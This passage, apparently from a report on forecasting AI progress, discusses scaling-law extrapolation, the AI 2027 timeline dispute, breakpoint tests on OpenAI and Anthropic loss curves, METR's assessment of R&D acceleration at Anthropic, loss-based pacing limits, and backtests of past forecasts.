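The wrong-token figures in the third column follow a power law exactly, but the accuracy scores in the last column do not. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two accuracy scores would predict 31% at a compute of 1,000, about half the true figure. The forecaster could instead fit a power law to the wrong-token figures, extend it, and convert the result back into accuracy.

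That conversion assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, and on real tasks they often aren't. Using a continuous score also may not always remove the jump. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that even with continuous scores, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a certain point. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study of game-playing models by Neumann and Gros, who found a power law in Elo ratings but could not find one in test loss.

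Loss does better at predicting averages over many tasks. Sardana and colleagues found that it closely tracked their models' average score on a broad set of tests, although the same reduction in loss corresponded to a larger gain in score as models improved. A straight-line forecast of test score from loss would therefore have been too low there too.

### The AI 2027 dispute

The most public argument about which curve to fit concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group supported it with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

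One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizons, starting in 2025 at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The second curve is the faster-than-exponential form in the table above, with α = 0.1.

The two main forecasters also disagreed about the threshold. One put it at tasks of 1.5 months and the other, Eli Lifland, at 10 years. In working hours these are about 10 and 16 doublings away from 15 minutes, which gives the following waiting times before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research:

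| Threshold | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Moving to the harder threshold adds more than two years to the forecast on the exponential curve, but only about eight months on the other curve. An 80-fold disagreement about what counts as a superhuman coder therefore makes little difference to the forecast on that second curve.

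*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, showed that the accelerating curve reaches infinity after a time T/α, where T is the time the first doubling takes and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, that is 45 months, regardless of the starting level or the threshold. A Reddit user had lowered the starting value in the AI 2027 simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a drop of 36 doublings, and the median arrival date was still 2035. The forecast therefore depended heavily on α, yet the original model fixed it at 10% with no uncertainty and little explanation.

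Much of the argument was about whether growth should accelerate like this. The group suggested that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might need fewer new skills than going from one day to two. It also pointed to METR's finding that horizons had recently doubled every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months over the longer record. According to titotal, the first claim was unproven, and doubtful for AI models in particular, because they can learn short tasks from many more examples than long ones. The second was based on a handful of data points, which might show a temporary burst or a single shift to a faster exponential.

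The critique also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One had shrinking doubling times, and the other had a squared term, like the invented company's quadratic. Each curve had three adjustable numbers, and the two were almost indistinguishable over the range of the data. By 2030, the time horizon had reached infinity on the first curve and a few months on the second.

A second version of the group's model had the S-curve problem. It used scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to forecast when models would reach 1.5, the group's estimate of the best human's score. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that any ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. As titotal pointed out, all of those ceilings are above the target, and with a ceiling of 1.4, models would never reach it. The final simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the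 date instead of the fitted S-curve.

A widely shared graph also misled readers, who took it for the forecast even though the model had not produced it. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes. They paid a $500 bounty, promised corrections, and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. An updated model also treated α as uncertain. But they did not accept that the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, and argued that publishing a flawed model was still worthwhile because it showed their reasoning and gave others something to improve.

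Other readers disagreed about how much the mismatch with past data mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* said that titotal had in places demanded too close a match. *The practical value of flawed models* experimented with the simulation and set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero.

I think titotal was right about the particular curve, because nobody had given a good reason for 10%, and the date depended on it. But 0%, a constant doubling time, also needs a reason, and it is hard to defend if AI does a growing share of AI research.

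The group has since come to rely less on this one choice. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed disagreement over whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as a huge weakness, because it could lead to "vastly different predictions". The update added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates.

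The programmer method still needs a functional form. It assumes exponential growth in the speed-up minus 1, which is zero for a programmer who gets no help. Anthropic's staff surveys put the speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. Extrapolated this way, those raw figures reach the group's threshold of 20 times in about five months, compared with nearly ten if the speed-up itself grows exponentially. The forecasters did not use the raw figures, partly because employees may overestimate the benefit. Kokotajlo's more cautious inputs gave a forecast of May 2028.

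*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) gives several forecasts of when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A linear extrapolation of "research taste" gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the inputs. An exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say that an exponential may be too conservative, but that the employees may be too optimistic. Their full model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027.

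As of November 2026, the lead time is three months by one method and more than a year and a half by another. Showing both is a clear improvement on 2025, but several of the methods share inputs, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker support than it appears. The full model's date also depends on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is now progressing, from which the group infers that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

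So the group's recent model predicted too slow a rise on this measure, but that doesn't mean the 2025 curve was right. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 4.5 months, the doubling time after 20 months should be 2.5 months. METR's latest figure, for the 50% horizon, is about 3.6 months.

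## Claims that progress has sped up

People who claim that AI progress has sped up usually describe a steady trend until some date and a steeper one since, rather than the gradual change in growth that a quadratic allows. A forecaster who accepts this claim extends only the steeper trend, so a few recent models can determine the date when the forecast crosses a threshold.

### Testing for a bend

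A line with one bend has the equation

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes from b to b + c. If an analyst fixes τ beforehand, least squares finds the other three numbers as usual. With a bend at year 2, the invented company's slope rises by 52%, from 1.75 to 2.67 doublings a year, and the crossing moves from year 5.24 to 4.74. If the true trend were straight, chance would produce an improvement in fit this large about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11).

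Analysts rarely have a reason to fix the date beforehand. They normally try many dates and keep the one that fits best.

| Bend at year | Slope before | Slope after | Sum of squared residuals | p, if the date was fixed beforehand | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 2.32 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 5.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 2.42 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 4.74 |
| 2.5 | 1.91 | 2.88 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 4.64 |
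| 3 | 1.96 | 3.99 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 4.28 |

The search picks year 3, but its p-value of 0.09 is too low because it is the smallest of five. At the usual 5% standard, five tests of a straight trend could falsely detect a bend up to 25% of the time. The tests reuse the same models, which lowers that figure, so the correct p-value for year 3 is between 0.09 and 0.43. An analyst can find it by simulating thousands of straight trends with the same scatter, searching each one for its best bend, and counting how often the improvement is at least as large as the real one.

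Some analysts instead use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n), where S is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of points and k the number of fitted values. A lower score is better. The straight line scores −10.6 and the bend at year 3 scores −11.6, even with the date of the bend counted as a fitted value. Analysts who use BIC would therefore accept a bend that fails the 5% test, because BIC's penalty for extra fitted values is weak with only eight points.

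Only one model came out after year 3, so the steeper segment passes exactly through it. A one-off jump at that model, with no change in slope, fits the eight points equally well.

| Reading of the newest model | Slope afterwards | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| A fluke | 1.96 | 5.60 |
| A one-off jump | 1.96 | 5.08 |
| The start of a faster trend | 3.99 | 4.28 |

No test on these data can distinguish the jump from the faster trend. But their dates are almost ten months apart, and only the faster trend would set off a trigger like Anthropic's, which depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled.

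### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them all on one fixed set of its own code, held out of training. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the results. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit but plotted it as a hollow square so readers could see what they had excluded.

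Because loss is a logarithm, a fall of 0.022 raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%. The steep segment covers nine months at most, but at the fitted rates loss fell further in those months than it had from 2022 to the bend.

The factor of seven is the least certain part of the result. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, METR now says that loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as before, depending on the fit. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the early slope because that slope is close to zero. If the later slope is held at 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 would give a factor of 4, and one of 0.016 would give about 10.

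One explanation for the bend is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and used computing power it had not yet put into larger runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

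This explanation fits the record well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, though OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.5. OpenAI could already train a base model that good by then, so a chart by release date partly shows when it chose to build its products on one. METR's two fitted segments fall by an average of roughly 0.045 a year over the whole record, about twice the early rate. If gw is right, the fast pace should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

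Mowshowitz also reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into the tokens a model predicts. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model's losses on a passage total 200. The average loss per token is 0.80 if the old tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, but 0.83 if the new one splits it into 240, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change could hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the early slope too flat. But the change came almost two years before the bend, so it can't explain the steep fall in 2026. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

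The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. One worry is that newer models train on more code, so they may improve more at predicting OpenAI's code than text in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. To avoid this kind of problem, they compared the models on benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not be a fair comparison between different training sets. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better models.

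*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides the best evidence against the code explanation. Ivanov measured the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. But individual data sets agreed less consistently, and OpenAI's curve depends on a single data set. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing each model's training compute and its loss on several kinds of text.

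### Anthropic's curve, and why the indices did not bend

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account, since the company without a long pause in pretraining shows the weaker change in trend. But catching up can't explain all of the speedup if Anthropic, which had less to catch up on, sped up too.

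The bend also doesn't appear in two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the METR Capability Index. Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarises. Loss measures how well models predict the next token, but models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. Models can write at length in the tests behind both indices, so their scores depend on both abilities. Their explanation fits Kaplan's point that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

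Suppose an index rises by 16 points a year, and that before 2026, 2 of those points came from better prediction and 14 from better use of output. If the shares then reversed, to 14 and 2, loss would start falling much faster while the index kept rising at the same rate. This explanation is plausible, but it would be quite a coincidence for one source of progress to slow by about as much as the other sped up. METR presents it as a hypothesis in a note, and its notes get less review than its reports.

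### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the index from a table of models and benchmarks with many gaps, because few models take every test. It treats each score as the result of a model's ability θ and two properties of the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model scores 50% if its ability equals b, 73% if its ability is one unit above b, and 88% if it is two units above. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models that never took the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

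Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the previous two years. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the early scores, which are the least certain. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, twice as wide as GPT-5.2's. The starting date also matters. Google's GLaM model scored 109.0 in December 2021, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 three months later, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. Scores rose 7.9 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo, but only 4.2 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo. They then rose 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025,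 so this crude comparison gives a speed-up of about two or four times.

The date of the break is also odd, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months later. If reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a steeper slope, a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores. With Epoch AI's two slopes, a jump of about three points would move the fitted bend from September back to April.

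Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence that progress had sped up. It compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data, predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. This guards against flexible curves that fit the past well but predict badly. On the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

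The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for much. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend might not show up in its data. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Forecasters concerned with other capabilities, such as persuasion, would have little reason to assume the same speed-up.

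### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The 2024 break concerned the best models from any company. METR then looked for acceleration inside one company, Anthropic, where a speedup might be a sign that AI was accelerating AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

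The main chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as AECI. Bot Mutiny gives the main estimates:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main fit | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main fit | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
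| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last estimate is below the confidence interval of the main fit. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

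dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw the chart with only public models, with only the Opus series, and with no trend lines. The largest change came from Mythos, a new and stronger series. dprkay thinks Mythos brought a one-off jump followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that a jump with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks later, the ratio is 1.69. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out.

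Without Mythos, the recent models rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. The two rates can't both last, because the weaker series would soon overtake the stronger one. dprkay suspects that the other models are catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. dprkay concludes that Anthropic's pace is now about double the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026. dprkay also warns that the indices may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to new models, and that the apparent pattern may be noise.

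The cause of the acceleration matters more for forecasts than its exact size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If AI is the main cause, better models may speed up research further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away.

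nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that later took up METR's assessment, has a less dramatic explanation. The 2024 break in the ECI was really a break in OpenAI's trend. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled, it overtook the others, and its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and they took the lead in turn. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's break, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's break may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which it adopted later.

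METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. The two explanations differ more in their predictions. A one-time change in training should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight trend line, while AI-driven research should keep steepening it. One year of data after the break is too little to tell which prediction is right.

### What Anthropic redacted

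Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate concern, since a detailed account of what sped up research would help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher whose favoured explanation appears in the assessment only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't tell what it is.

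The redactions matter more because the estimates are so close to Anthropic's threshold of two years' normal progress in one year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

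No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Publishing the estimate with its range would have shown readers that the company might already have crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

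### How much a forecaster can rely on

METR found faster progress at Anthropic in every analysis it tried, though a speed-up to 1.1 times the old rate would hardly matter. Epoch AI also found the 2024 acceleration in programming and mathematics whichever of four ways it prepared its data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress. OpenAI's faster pretraining gains in 2026 are consistent with both gw's account and the tokenizer problem. The gains would disappear only if they were a measurement artefact, which Ivanov's results and Anthropic's curve make less likely.

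The evidence doesn't support the factor of seven, or any confident claim that AI caused most of the acceleration or that the fastest recent pace will continue. A forecaster should calculate two dates for crossing the capability threshold, one at the recent rate and one assuming the recent gains were a one-off. If the safeguards wouldn't be ready by the earlier date, the company has a reason to start building them now.

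### Limits based on loss

The two companies published their curves as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

When a limit would take effect depends on which segment of METR's line continues. If OpenAI agreed to stop when its loss was 0.1 below its current level, it would reach that point in under eight months at the recent rate, but in four and a half years at the earlier rate. If regulators expected the earlier rate, developers could reach the limit long before anyone had worked out how to test the milestone.

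Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks a loss limit would need other rules alongside it. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's objections, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of the first effect. At equal loss, the 19 open-weight models still improved by 6.9 ECI points a year, which is 52% of the overall rate for leading open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve their speed of progress. The invented company's lead time would then grow from 1.74 years to about 3.3 (2.3 to 5.0 given the interval). Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer, especially if companies put all their effort into the remaining ways to improve.

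Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity but prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so a stolen method or a relaxed limit could lead to a sudden surge in capabilities. They also warn that companies could game the measure. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but companies might find subtler ones, such as using an odd tokenizer or training data that raises the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and think a third party could fairly easily build one shared test set for all developers.

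## How past extrapolations have turned out

Regulators who set a limit on loss would want to know roughly when developers will reach it. Researchers can check how accurate such predictions have been, because many of the models covered by earlier forecasts now exist. Where nobody published a forecast in time, a researcher can run a backtest by fitting a curve to only the older data and comparing its predictions with the newer data.

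### Backtesting the invented company

The invented company can run a backtest at every release after the third, predicting each new model from a line through the earlier ones:

| Models in the fit | Next release (year) | Predicted y | 80% prediction interval | Measured y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.60 | 0.85 to 6.35 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.90 | 3.72 to 6.08 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.53 | 4.69 to 6.37 | 6.3 |
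| 6 | 3 | 6.91 | 6.06 to 7.76 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7.89 | 7.18 to 8.59 | 8.9 |

The predictions missed by an average of 0.54 doublings, and the three largest misses were all too low.

These tests cover only six months, while the company's real forecast covers 1.74 years. A line through the first five models, extended by 18 months, predicts a capability of 7.27 for the newest model, which corresponds to about a third of the task length it actually managed. On that line, a capability of 8.9 would arrive at year 4.44, eleven months later than it did. If the current forecast is also eleven months late, the crossing will come at year 4.3, before the safeguards are ready at year 5.0.

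A backtest can also make a forecasting method look more accurate than it is, because the analyst already knows the results. Someone who tries ten curves and reports the one with the best backtest has in effect fitted it to the newer data as well. Preregistration prevents this by having the forecaster publish the prediction and the method before the result exists.

### Scoring forecasts that have intervals

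The simplest check on a set of intervals is coverage, the share of them that contain the outcome. Four of the company's five 80% intervals contained the outcome, which is exactly the right rate. But with only five forecasts, intervals with a true coverage of 50% would have a 19% chance of doing at least this well, assuming the forecasts are independent.

Coverage also rewards vagueness, since a wide enough interval always contains the outcome. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. For an 80% interval, one such rule adds the interval's width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

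| 80% interval for the eighth model | Score if it reaches 8.0 | Score if it reaches 8.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 to 8.1 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| 7.18 to 8.59 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 6.5 to 9.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A narrow forecast interval scores better than a wide one if it contains the outcome, but much worse if it doesn't. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals for scaling laws contain the outcome too rarely at compute levels beyond the data.

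### Predicting loss

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) ran an unusually large set of backtests. They collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families, with models in the same family differing only in size and amount of training data. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, holding out the largest models in each family and predicting their loss from the smaller ones.

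One study of scaling laws found that predictions of a model's loss were typically off by about 4% at best. It describes this as close to the limit, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Large extrapolations were sometimes accurate, as in the Pythia family, where predictions stayed reliable for a model 34 times as large as those used to fit the scaling law.

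For another family, OPT, a scaling law with some constants taken from other models was used to predict the loss of the 175-billion-parameter version. The error was 15% when the fit included models up to 30 billion parameters, 25% when it stopped at 13 billion and 37% when it stopped at 8.7 billion. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18% across all the families.

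The choice of data points greatly affected accuracy. With ordinary fits to OPT and Pythia, some errors exceeded 15%, but leaving out data from the first 10 billion tokens of each training run brought them down to between 4% and 10%. A single odd model could also spoil a fit, so Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that even an error of 4% can mean a long delay. The table below uses the power law from the first section, with an exponent of 0.05, and assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year.

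| Error in loss | Error in the compute needed | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 11 days |
| 1% | 22% | 1.7 months |
| 4% | 2.2 times | 7 months |
| 15% | 16 times | 2 years |

If the loss is approaching a floor, the same percentage errors move the date even further.

Some recent forecasts have missed by much less than 4%. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a set of models called Delphi and preregistered a forecast of the final loss for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual value. The largest run used about 300 times as much compute as any run used to fit the forecast.

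*Meta Models* (2026) used Delphi to compare forecasting methods, fitting each to 81 smaller runs and predicting the loss of seven larger ones. The Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a standard fit of the Chinchilla equation was off by 0.149. The most accurate method corrected the Chinchilla fit with TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction model for tables of data, and had an average error of 0.009. Its error grew from 0.005 at about three times the compute in the fit to 0.032 at 333 times. However, this method was tested after the results of the larger runs were known, whereas the Marin team made its forecast beforehand.

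For each of four data sets, including the Delphi runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits whose estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed at least 14-fold. Marin's team therefore had to choose well among curves that fitted the data, and one success isn't enough to tell how often a team will manage that.

Marin has since tried again with a different design, a 129-billion-parameter model that uses only 16 billion of its parameters at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 about a month before the run finished, and that the model's actual loss was lower. Scaling laws have also predicted loss accurately outside text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. All five losses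 were within 1% of the prediction.

In each of these successes, the researchers kept to one training recipe and knew how much compute the large run would use. Safety forecasters have to make predictions about models whose recipes nobody has invented yet. Even a perfect scaling law for OpenAI's 2025 recipe would not have predicted when in 2026 its models' loss would begin to fall several times faster.

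### Predicting test scores

Forecasts of test scores have a worse record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an experiment by Gadre and colleagues that compared models' loss with their scores on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

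The 39% figure describes the shapes of the curves, not how often forecasts succeed, because Lourie and colleagues did not measure prediction errors. Some of the irregular tasks might still be roughly predictable. Sudden jumps are the most worrying for safety, since a straight line fitted to the flat part before a jump predicts high scores later than they occur.

Research groups sometimes found differently shaped scaling trends on the same test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell, while another group's models followed a clean scaling law. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On another test, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

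Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which training data appeared to give better test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded to capability across changes in scale, model design and tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. Companies don't share their training data, so a forecaster comparing their models can't assume the data is the same.

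Owen measured forecast errors in a 2024 study of published language models. Owen's predictions for models with ten times the compute of those in the fit were off by an average of 6 percentage points on the overall score for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The average error on individual tasks was 18 points, which is large for a developer who wants to forecast one dangerous skill.

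Researchers who train their own models can predict some test scores more accurately. One group trained models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU, a broad exam. The errors were 1.3% or less. On four other tasks, whose scores were mostly noisier, the average error was 6.9 points.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models instead of training their own. They summarised each model's results on standard benchmarks as three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models, and used these numbers to predict scores on harder tasks. They fitted their method to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones.

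Ruan and colleagues' predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on training compute, even for arithmetic and word puzzles at which small models had seemed hopeless. Their method also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of models that scored at least 10 points lower. They preregistered their curves in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 newer models. The curves predicted their performance well.

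The method needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so someone has to train the model first. A developer could use it to estimate what a finished model can do before running an expensive test of dangerous abilities. It can't predict when future models will gain an ability unless the forecaster also extrapolates the benchmark scores.

One forecast from 2025 predicted that at the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, and that agents not specially tuned for the test would solve 54%. The figure for the best agents is easier to check because companies publish their best scores. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists as a milestone on this test for November 2025.

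The forecast was therefore about 6 points too high. The forecasters had warned that it might be too low, because their method left out the gains from letting models use more computing power while they work. AI 2027's forecast for the same test was also too high. In a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that the scenario required 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

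### Forecasts of time horizons

Several people have published dated forecasts of METR's time horizon. Some were too high and others too low, but most forecasts for 2025 were too high. GPT-5, released that August, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo's thread compared the 80% figure with AI 2027's accelerating curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

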